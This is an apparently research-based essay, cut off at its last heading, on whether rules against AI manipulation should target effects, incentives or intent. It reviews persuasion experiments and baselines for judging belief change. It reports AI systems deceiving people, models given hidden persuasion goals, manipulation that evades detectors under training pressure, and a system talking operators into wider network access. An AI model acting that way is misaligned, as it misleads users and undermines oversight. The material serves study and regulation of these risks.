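# Effects, incentives or intent: which target for rules against manipulation still works when AI out-persuades people

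## The three targets and what makes one workable

Researchers in law, philosophy and computer science who study manipulation by artificial intelligence (AI) examine how AI systems change what people believe or choose, and which of those changes are illegitimate. Chatbots, social media feeds and automated advertising all influence people, and often people want them to. For example, a student who asks a tutoring program for help with fractions wants it to change how she thinks about them. Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers have started to write rules against manipulative influence and to build safeguards that catch it.

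An inspector has to infer manipulation from something she can check, because she cannot observe it directly in a conversation. Existing rules differ on what that something is. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2023 wording of the European Union's draft ban on manipulative AI, which covers techniques with "the objective to or the effect of materially distorting" a person's behaviour. Either the aim or the effect is enough, provided that significant harm follows or is likely. In finance, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that US law requires market manipulation to be intentional, while UK law does not.

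The target of a rule or safeguard is what it checks to determine whether influence is manipulative. The three main candidates are effects (what the system does to people), incentives (what its training rewards) and intent (what it is trying to do).

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence. Manipulation, as El-Sayed and colleagues define it, exploits a person's biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade their decision. Deception instils a false belief, but manipulation does not have to. For example, playing on someone's guilt may move them while all their beliefs stay true. Manipulation interferes with a person's judgment, whereas coercion leaves it intact but removes all but one acceptable option, which the person then rationally takes.

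El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to hold in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) uses the term "identification question" for the problem of telling which forms of influence are manipulative. Most philosophical accounts treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each gets some cases wrong. If manipulation has to be hidden, a teenager who openly nags her parents for a phone is not manipulating them. A definition that covers any influence outside rational argument would include graphic warnings about smoking.

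Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, adds the example of an applicant who dresses smartly for a job interview, and raises the suspicion that no definition will capture every case of manipulation. He lists presenting more relevant information than the listener can assess as a manipulative technique, which matters a good deal for AI. A system could do this without writing a false or emotive sentence.

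The same disagreement appears in current work on AI, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for instance, defines manipulation as influencing a decision by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" the person's capacity to reason. That definition is sensible, but it covers both the system ("deliberately") and what happened in the person ("circumventing"). An inspector still has to decide which to examine, and what to conclude if the two findings conflict.

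### From four axes to three targets

Carroll and colleagues sorted the elements of earlier definitions of manipulation into four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They did not try to settle the definition itself. The three targets come from these axes.

A system has an incentive to influence people when influencing them in some way raises its reward, the score that training pushes it to increase. For example, a recommender system (the software that picks posts or videos for each user) may be rewarded for the time users spend watching. It then has an incentive to make their tastes more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep watching. Checking incentives means studying the training set-up, including the data as well as the reward, since a language model can learn manipulative habits by imitating the text it trains on.

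Intent here means that the system selects its output because of the effect it will have on a person. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, and they take no position on whether it has a mind or moral status. The notion of intent helps us tell a pattern of manipulation from an accident. A system trying out actions more or less at random during training may once produce a manipulative message and be rewarded for it, but that alone does not show that it will reliably act this way.

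The effects target comes from the harm axis but is broader. Showing harm means showing that a person would have been better off without the influence, which requires defining "better off." Carroll and colleagues expect that to be politically fraught in any realistic setting. An inspector of effects can start more modestly, by comparing the person's belief or choice after the influence with a baseline belief or choice, though choosing the baseline still requires value judgments.

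Covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her, is better used as evidence than as a fourth target. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation; on their view, a person who knows about the influence and assents to it is being persuaded. Tarsney (2024) disagrees in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, arguing that people can know an advertisement or a political message is influencing them and still be manipulated by it. Covertness is also impractical as a target for rules. Hardly any user understands how an AI system produces its output, so, as Carroll and colleagues observe, the behaviour of many systems may already be covert. If nearly every system counts as covert, the test does little to identify the manipulative ones. Recognisable tactics in the text, such as false urgency, are also better used as evidence,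 which may point to a harmful effect or to an intent behind it.

An inspector's verdict on the same system can depend on which target she checks. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never do so, because it had too little data or capacity to learn how. In Tarsney's example, a political campaign sends out thousands of AI-written messages, some of them misleading, though nobody on the staff meant to mislead anyone. This example is a problem for any rule that looks for intent in the humans behind a system.

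### Why the standards people apply to one another may not be enough

Between people, norms against manipulation work tolerably well without any of this. Tarsney begins his explanation with examples of what people tolerate. A lawyer professes confidence in a client's innocence that she does not feel. A carmaker advertises its safety award and leaves out that a competitor won another from a more credible organisation. He thinks such things do limited damage because people understand human psychology well enough to expect them and adjust, and because speakers and listeners have roughly equal intellectual and communicative abilities, which limits what anyone can gain by subtle means. Swindling someone out of her life savings, for example, usually takes outright lies rather than carefully selected truths.

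Both protections weaken with AI. People have no inborn feel for how these systems work and no long shared experience of dealing with them. The rough parity may also disappear. Tarsney expects AI systems to be able to write individual messages to millions of people, and thinks they may learn to mislead very effectively without breaking any ordinary rule of honesty. Trust makes people more vulnerable. Tarsney admits that he follows navigation apps so blindly that one could easily steer him past particular billboards. He concludes that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people impose on each other.

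The parity seems always to have been partly a fiction, since a large advertiser and its customers have never been equals. This only slightly weakens the argument. Carroll and colleagues note that anti-manipulation law can already protect the weaker side where power is severely unequal, so stricter rules for AI would extend an existing practice. Relying on rival persuaders to cancel each other out would also be rash. In Tarsney's example, one party in an election gets access to a better system a few months before the other.

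Tarsney prefers to target effects for a separate reason. If a system can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers, it is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". But he allows in a footnote that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances than one that deceives without intending to. So someone who cares only about effects could still have a reason to look for intent, as a way of predicting them.

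The loss of parity is a matter of degree, and so is superhuman persuasiveness. A system is superhumanly persuasive if it can change beliefs or choices more than the best human persuaders can under the same conditions, which can fall far short of mind control. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The advantage vanished against coached debaters once the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. There is no obvious threshold past which people become defenceless and every check fails at once. A given target probably works well at one level of persuasive power and worse at the next.

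### A householder asks about a heat pump

I will use one example for all three targets. A householder asks an AI assistant whether a heat pump, an electric device that warms a home by drawing heat from the outside air or the ground, will save her money. Her credence that it will (her degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) is 0.40 before the conversation and 0.85 after it. If she had instead spent a day studying all the public evidence, her credence would have been 0.60.

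The 0.60 is the probability this householder would give under what Tarsney calls semi-ideal conditions, in which a person has been shown all the publicly available information relevant to a question and has had adequate time to think about it. He calls them "semi-ideal" because they do not guarantee that she reasons well or knows the truth. An energy engineer might give very different odds. Normally nobody would know the householder's figure, since she never spends that day.

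An inspector of effects would compare her 0.85 with a baseline, perhaps the 0.40 she started from or the 0.60 she would have reached. An inspector of incentives would check whether training rewarded the assistant more for moving people's beliefs about purchases like this one. An inspector of intent would check whether the assistant chose what it wrote because of the effect it would have on her.

### Four requirements

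Tarsney also sets conditions for a good definition. It should reach beyond literal falsehood, it should not depend on attributing mental states to AI, and it should measure people against what they themselves would endorse, leaving aside what an authority thinks they ought to believe. These are reasonable aims, but the condition about mental states goes a long way towards ruling out intent before anyone has compared it with the alternatives. The yardstick below leaves that open. It comes from no statute or paper, and its only purpose is to put the same demands to effects, incentives and intent. A workable target meets four requirements:

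1. Someone can check it before harm occurs.
2. It still separates helpful from manipulative influence as persuasive power grows.
3. It holds when developers train or select systems against it.
4. It does not rely on human judgment that the influence may already have altered.

Timing matters because some harms are hard to undo. By the time the householder complains about bad advice, she may already have a heat pump installed. A lost election, or an AI system that has persuaded people to let it onto other computers, is much worse. Early checking is harder when influence is slow. Carroll and colleagues warn that some manipulative schemes may show their effects only over long periods, and that these effects may be too subtle to notice during a typical laboratory study.

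A target also fails if it cannot separate help from manipulation, because it then condemns both. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues answer with the example of a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it never changed their beliefs. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has a cruder version of the problem, because it counts a significant shift of opinion as a sign of "successful persuasion and manipulation". An excellent teacher and an excellent con artist would both score highly on that measure, and the better they got at their work, the less the score would distinguish them.

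The demand about training comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once somebody optimises for it. Suppose a developer penalises an assistant whenever a detector flags its output as manipulative. The assistant may learn not to manipulate, or it may learn to manipulate in ways the detector misses, and the detector's readings will look equally good in both cases. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a company tries ten versions of an assistant and releases the one that passes the check and sells the most heat pumps, that choice can also favour manipulation the check misses. Carroll and colleagues describe something similar in recommender systems, where repeated retraining and tuning might favour long-term manipulative strategies even though each round optimises only a short-term measure.

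The last requirement concerns the people whose word a check relies on, because the system may have persuaded them. A check could ask users whether a system treated them fairly, and Carroll and colleagues discuss asking whether they approve of a change in themselves once it has happened. But a householder at 0.85 would judge the assistant's fairness partly in the light of beliefs the assistant has just given her. There is some evidence that people are poor judges of this. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A system can also persuade an auditor who questions it at length or a rater who scores its answers for a living.

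## How persuasive AI systems are compared with people

How urgent the four requirements are depends on how much more persuasive AI systems already are than people. The most direct evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and registered each design before collecting data. In total, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations.

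### Contests with human persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text chat with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the researchers subtracted that group's change in opinion from the change among the other participants. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

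| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Online recruits, not selected for skill | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Laypeople who won a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World-championship debaters, with about an hour and a half of practice conversations | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

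The experts could research the issues beforehand and competed for bonuses of £1,000, so they probably didn't lose for lack of effort. Across the first two experiments, the AI moved opinion 13.9 points further than the control conversations did, and no individual human persuader did better. The AI still had a 6.0-point lead over the 71% of human conversations in which the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts.

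The second experiment gave elite debaters a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI's messages normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 50 to 60 words and took a minute and a half or longer. When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds a message, it lost 4.2 points of persuasive effect and matched the coached debaters. The result doesn't show whether length or speed mattered more, because the researchers restricted both at once. A model may also write worse when it has to be brief.

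The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can move a survey slider without giving anything up. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and its donors also gave more. However, only £1 was at stake for each participant, and canvassers don't usually work by typing.

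### More claims, faster

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive than people because it makes more factual claims. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation, such as a figure for what a policy would cost. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed-down one about 12. Slowing the AI down also lowered participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned by almost 12 points each, about twice the drop in ratings for enjoyment or feeling understood.

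Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That figure overstates how predictable any one conversation is, since averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of the noise. It is more telling that the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI once they adjusted for the number of claims. This is still a correlation, and it doesn't explain why claims work. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that suits the particular listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

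Earlier experiments by the same group come closer to showing cause. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues, randomly assigning persuasion strategies to the models. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting an argument in the listener's moral terms and drawing out the listener's experiences at length, both techniques from human campaigning, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

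Personalisation, which features in many warnings about AI persuasion, made little difference. The researchers gave models each participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine facts about their background and politics. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. The result is weaker evidence about long-term use, because an assistant that has talked to someone every day for a year would have far more information about them than the models in these experiments had.

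Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Across all models, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The inaccurate claims do not seem to have been what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A model pushed to make many claims probably just makes more inaccurate ones. In the 2026 experiments, too, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasive effect. Some of the newer models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

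The number of claims AI makes explains its effect on opinions better than its effect on actions. It may explain why AI out-argues debaters without explaining why it raises more money than canvassers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects ranging from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. In the second of their two studies, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Across strategies and models, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing. Attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who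 already did.

### Truthful and deceptive persuasion

Political opinions rarely have an agreed right answer, which makes it hard to tell whether a persuader left people better informed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to two-option questions, while a partner tried to steer them by chat towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing. The AI partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

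Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and human partners 59.9%. The gap was small when the persuader argued for the right answer, at 88.6% against 85.1%, and larger when the persuader argued for a wrong one, at 45.7% against 35.4%. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Claude raised that to 82.4% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. The gap may be smaller for truthful persuasion partly because people could already answer many questions unaided, which left them little room to improve. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found that it was more persuasive than humans only when deceiving, although the human scores came from the first study.

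Claude's lead also shrank with use. It was about 13 points over the human partners on the first question and fell by roughly a point with each question after that. The decline was clear only when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). There was no such drop for human persuaders. People can evidently learn to distrust an AI persuader, but they have to notice when it is wrong. The quiz takers often knew enough to do that, but the householder asking about heat pumps probably would not.

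Liu and colleagues offer a rival explanation for the AI's advantage. Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", than people did, and they found a statistical link between those words and compliance. In the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the humans, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Both results could be right, because a confident tone may matter more in a brief exchange over a trivia question than in a 15-minute one about public policy. The evidence that the volume of information explains the advantage is stronger overall, because it includes experiments that changed how much information the AI supplied.

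### The case for a ceiling

These experiments show that AI has an advantage over experts in text conversation, but that is far from being able to persuade anyone of anything. An average shift of 13.9 points leaves most firm opponents of a policy still opposed to it. Most attempts to push quiz takers towards a wrong answer failed, even when Claude made them. The researchers have also narrowed their claim. In the first version of the 2026 paper, as quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026), they wrote that the AI had beaten "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". In the current version, they refer only to the experts they tested and allow that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. A friend or a family doctor might too, since all the human persuaders were strangers to the people they were persuading.

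There are also reasons to expect progress to slow. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model would add about 1.6 points of persuasive effect, so a hundredfold increase would add only about 3.2. Adding more claims seems to bring similarly diminishing returns. In the 2026 experiments, persuasive effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, and was about 4 points higher with 37 claims than with 12. If that pattern held, another 4 points would take more than 110 claims, or one every seven or eight seconds of a 14-minute chat, which few people could read, let alone take in.

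The effects also fade. Among participants in the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision. In the earlier experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

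Outside these studies, persuaders also have to get people to listen. Participants were paid volunteers, and each heard from only one persuader. A voter in an election also hears from the other side and can stop reading at any time. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 15-minute political conversations are hard to arrange outside a paid survey, and that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

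This case is good against predictions of mind control but weaker against the claim that AI will become considerably more persuasive, because developers can also improve persuasion without adding computation. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. That difference is larger than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers also built a simple add-on that scored a dozen or more possible replies and sent the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial one. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

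The problem of getting people's attention also looks different outside politics. A campaign has to find people willing to talk about tax policy with a machine, but the householder started the conversation herself because she wanted a question answered. If she signs a contract for the heat pump that week, it matters little that her enthusiasm will have faded by the spring. An advantage of a few points may be enough to change many such decisions, and a ceiling on persuasiveness well above current performance would not prevent that.

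### Why neither a large effect nor a crude tactic identifies manipulation

If AI systems change opinions mainly by supplying more information faster, an inspector cannot recognise manipulation from the size of its effect. Liu and colleagues' quiz illustrates how a teacher and a con artist can change beliefs by similar amounts. Claude raised participants' accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones.

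The same goes for the householder, whose credence rose by 0.45 and overshot her semi-ideal 0.60. Suppose a neighbour starts at 0.10 and an assistant's fair summary of the evidence takes him to 0.60. He has no cause for complaint, even though his credence moved by 0.50, further than hers. A limit on how far an assistant may shift people's beliefs could therefore forbid the fair summary he received and allow the slanted one she received.

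Looking for crude tactics does not help much more. An inspector who read the householder's conversation might find three dozen statements about running costs, grants and insulation, but no appeals to guilt or false deadlines. Those statements could still have pushed her past 0.60 if the assistant left out the facts on the other side or supplied more than she could weigh, which Cohen lists as a manipulative technique. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to think of counterarguments, but an honest expert trying to help quickly might write in much the same way.

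Fact-checking would catch some of this. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 experiments, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate, and a rule against false statements would cover all of them. But accurate claims seem to persuade about as well as inaccurate ones, so a developer could probably remove the false claims and lose little persuasive power. The assistant would then pass every fact-check, even if it presented only the facts that favored one side.

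Tactics may be a better guide when the aim is to get someone to act. In the petition experiments, leading people through a series of small commitments raised signing by 20.6 points, compared with 16.2 for giving them information about the issue. An assistant can keep to facts if its developer wants the householder to think well of heat pumps. But if the developer wants her to sign an installation contract by the end of the conversation, pressure might help, and an inspector would have more tactics to find.

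## Measuring effects against a baseline

An inspector who judges an AI system by its effects has to choose a baseline. The inspector can't tell just from the rise in the householder's credence from 0.40 to 0.85 whether the assistant informed or misled her. Researchers have proposed several baselines, but each leads to wrong judgments in some cases, even with today's systems.

The case for targeting effects is mostly practical. Harmful influence does the same damage whatever goes on inside the system. Tarsney adds that even if philosophers agreed that AI systems had intentions, someone would still have to work out what a particular system intended by a particular message.

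Some researchers try to avoid the problem by asking only whether a system behaves as if it intended to change people. Tarsney thinks most of the difficulty remains, because a system's behaviour might be too erratic to fit any single aim and still push people's beliefs steadily in one direction. He also objects to definitions on which manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. People might come to trust a reliable assistant so completely that they act on its advice without thinking it over, and make wise choices as a result. The assistant could count as manipulative under such a definition, though it would not under a test of effects.

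*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, however, treats an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, whatever the outcome. A rule that targets only effects misses attempts that fail.

### The person's starting point

The simplest baseline is the person's state before the influence. It is easy to record, and the system can't have influenced it yet. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used it for one of their measures of unwanted influence in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, but called it "very crude" because it treats every change as suspect. People often change their minds for good reasons, yet with a baseline of 0.40, any conversation that moved the householder's opinion would be suspect.

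Training a system to serve people's starting preferences can also do harm. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a therapy chatbot whose training rewards whatever a patient, Charlie, approves of at the outset. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy habits of thought, the training will favour encouraging them, even if he would have questioned them later. The researchers call this lock-in. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant motivates him until he becomes one. He then dislikes the life, even though the assistant did everything right by the standard of his original wishes.

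### What would have happened without the system

People's beliefs and tastes would have changed somewhat anyway, so a fairer comparison is with where they would have ended up without the system. Carroll and colleagues (2022) called the changes that would happen anyway natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would have measured how a user's tastes develop when he can see and take in all the available content, with no recommender choosing for him. Nobody can collect such data, so they used a feed of randomly chosen items as a stand-in.

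They used records of what users had seen and chosen to train a model that could predict how users' tastes would develop under a different recommender. This let them simulate users with a random feed. To judge a recommender, they compared how much its users valued items when they chose them with how much they would have valued the same items if the random feed had shaped their tastes. A large gap suggests that the recommender has moved people's tastes towards whatever it shows them.

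The researchers tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but its choices scored −1.09 when judged by users' natural tastes, meaning those they would have had with the random feed. When the researchers also penalised it for departing from users' initial and natural tastes, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score by natural tastes rose to 4.57. However, they had designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they couldn't guarantee that the results would apply to real people, whose tastes are more complicated and can't be observed directly.

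A random feed is also an odd stand-in for natural conditions, since few people would choose one. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that some users like the way a recommender changes their tastes, and a comparison with a random feed would penalise those changes too. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues conceded that using a natural-shift baseline means giving up on AI helping people develop better than they would alone.

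For the householder, the comparison depends on what she would have done if she hadn't asked the assistant. She might have phoned an installer who works on commission and come away with a credence of 0.90. An assistant that left her at 0.85 would then look harmless, or even mildly helpful.

### Control groups

Nobody can observe what one person would have believed after a conversation that didn't take place, but researchers can estimate it for a group by randomly assigning people either to talk to the system or to do something else. Akbulut and colleagues did this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

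Participants answered a question on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy or how they would split money between a safe fund and a risky one. About two-thirds of them then chatted with the model for at least five exchanges, and the rest read a set of cards. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to favour the risky fund. They told one version to use manipulative tactics, and gave the other only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The cards were one-sided too, so every participant got a slanted case.

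The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the side the model or the cards promoted.

| Subject | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model clearly beat the cards in finance and public policy. In health, it did so only when the researchers told it to manipulate. In finance, it got more people to stake a real bonus on their chosen investment (60–62%, compared with 52% with the cards), but had no clear effect on what people did with their money in the other two subjects.

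*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, reports that the AI was least effective on health. Its lead over the cards was smallest there, but the model that the researchers told to manipulate switched more people in health than in public policy. The comparison with the cards matters even more among people who were undecided or already leaned the way the model was pushing. The model moved 59% of them much further in that direction in health and 49% in finance, while the cards alone did the same to 58% in health and 17% in finance. The model's lead over the cards in this group was therefore 32 percentage points in finance and 1 point in health.

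The health cards carried lively reviews from a fictional focus group ("Out cold in 15 minutes!"), while the finance cards summarised the arguments of fictional analysts. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. They also suggest that the model's built-in caution about health made it duller to talk to, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health.

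The researchers used one-sided cards, similar to a slanted leaflet, as the control, so they measured how much more persuasive the model was than the cards. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral topic, so they measured the AI's whole effect. A regulator would probably choose the cards to learn what chatbots add to existing advertising, but would need the neutral chat to learn how far chatbots move people overall.

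Neither kind of control group shows whether the influence was bad for anyone. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because ordinary persuasion may account for some of the change. They also invented the funds and supplements, so there was no public evidence for judging whether people who switched ended up better or worse informed.

An AI judge searched the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. The judge found at least one in 30.3% of the model's responses when the researchers had told the model to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when they hadn't. But the share of people who switched sides was similar (49% against 46%, a difference that could be chance). Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less persuasive, while those in which the model disparaged some other group, or cast doubt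 on sources such as the news media, tended to be more persuasive. These correlations don't show which tactics work, since the model may have turned to guilt when people were already resisting. The researchers did not count tactics in the health conversations, where telling the model to manipulate made a clear difference.

A baseline from one country may not suit another either. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. King also warns that behaviour in these experiments doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them. Google DeepMind still bases its tests for harmful manipulation on this research and has added an exploratory danger threshold for that capability to its safety framework.

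### The person's own wishes

Asking the person seems like the way to find out whether a change is welcome. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* argues that it is the only way to separate welcome changes from manipulative ones, because doing so requires knowing the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. A man who watches celebrity gossip every night may wish he cared less about it, and he would be grateful to a recommender that gradually interested him in something else.

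If people state their wishes in advance, the system has had no chance to shape those wishes. The householder could tell the assistant that she wants to understand the running costs and doesn't want a sales pitch. But few people have settled wishes about how their opinion of heat pumps should develop. Most would say something like "change my mind if the evidence is good enough", and to apply that, an inspector would still need to know how the evidence should have affected the householder's beliefs.

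Earlier wishes can also conflict with later ones. In an example from Carroll and colleagues (2024), Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to override one of her wishes.

Later approval relies on the person's judgment after the system has influenced her. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would at first want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but once converted he would want to see nothing else. If the system's score depends on Bob's final opinion, it scores best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues see a similar weakness in the usual method of training chatbots on human feedback, where people compare a model's responses after reading them. A response can win such a comparison by flattering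 the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts.

### Semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney's baseline is what a person would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, such as the householder's day with the public evidence. He calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to leave a person's beliefs further from the ones she would endorse under those conditions. He calls it manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to leave her choice further from the one she would endorse. A statement can be any length, including a whole conversation. Both definitions concern what a statement tends to do, so one bad outcome does not prove it deceptive or manipulative.

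Tarsney uses "endorse" to refer to what a fully informed person would advise her uninformed self to do, which may differ from what she would do herself. A fully informed householder, for example, has no need for a second quote from another installer, but she could still advise her uninformed self to get one.

He measures people against their own informed views, rather than against the truth, to rule out paternalism. If the goal were for people to hold justified beliefs, a system might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that more people correctly concluded that vaccines are generally safe. Most people would call that deception, but a standard based on justified belief would permit it and might require it.

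To apply the definition to the householder, an inspector needs a measure of the distance between two credences. Tarsney mentions a standard one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, without working through an example. Let q be the credence the householder would endorse if informed, and p the credence she actually has. For a yes-or-no question, one version of the formula is:

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

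The measure divides the informed probability of each answer by the probability the householder gives it, takes the natural logarithm of each ratio, and averages the two logarithms, weighting each by the informed probability of that answer. The result is zero when the two credences match, and it rises without limit as her credence approaches certainty in either direction. It can be read as the extra surprise she should expect from holding credence p if the informed credence is right.

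The householder's informed credence is 0.60, which gives these distances:

| Her credence | Divergence from 0.60 |
|---|---|
| 0.40 (before the conversation) | 0.081 |
| 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.023 |
| 0.85 (after the conversation) | 0.183 |

The conversation moved her in the right direction, since the evidence supports a credence above 0.40. But it misled her overall, because it took her so far past 0.60 that she ended more than twice as far from it as she began. A conversation that took her to 0.70 would also have overshot, but it would have helped her overall, as would any other overshoot that stopped short of about 0.78.

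Her choice needs a separate test. Suppose she would have kept her old boiler for another year if she hadn't talked to the assistant, but she signs a contract for a heat pump after the conversation. The conversation was manipulative if, once informed, she would consider signing worse than waiting. If she would instead think a 60% chance of saving money was good enough, the assistant deceived her about the savings but didn't manipulate her choice.

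This baseline works where a limit on the size of the effect failed. The neighbour who started at 0.10 moved further than the householder. But if his informed credence is also 0.60, the fair summary reduced his divergence from 0.751 to zero, and nobody would accuse the assistant of misleading him.

However, a small change in the householder's informed credence would reverse the verdict. If it were 0.65 instead of 0.60, her divergence would fall slightly during the conversation, from 0.127 to 0.122, and the same conversation would count as helpful. Few people could state their considered opinion that precisely, even after a day of reading. Averaging over many people would reduce the error if it isn't the same for all of them.

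Tarsney's definition is also lenient when people start out badly informed. Suppose the neighbour had the householder's slanted conversation and it moved him from 0.10 to 0.85. His divergence would fall from 0.751 to 0.183, so the assistant would pass under the definition, although he ended up just as overconfident as she did. An inspector could catch such cases with a stricter test than Tarsney's, one that compares the slanted answer's effect on him with the effect a fair answer would have had.

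### Choosing a baseline is a value judgment

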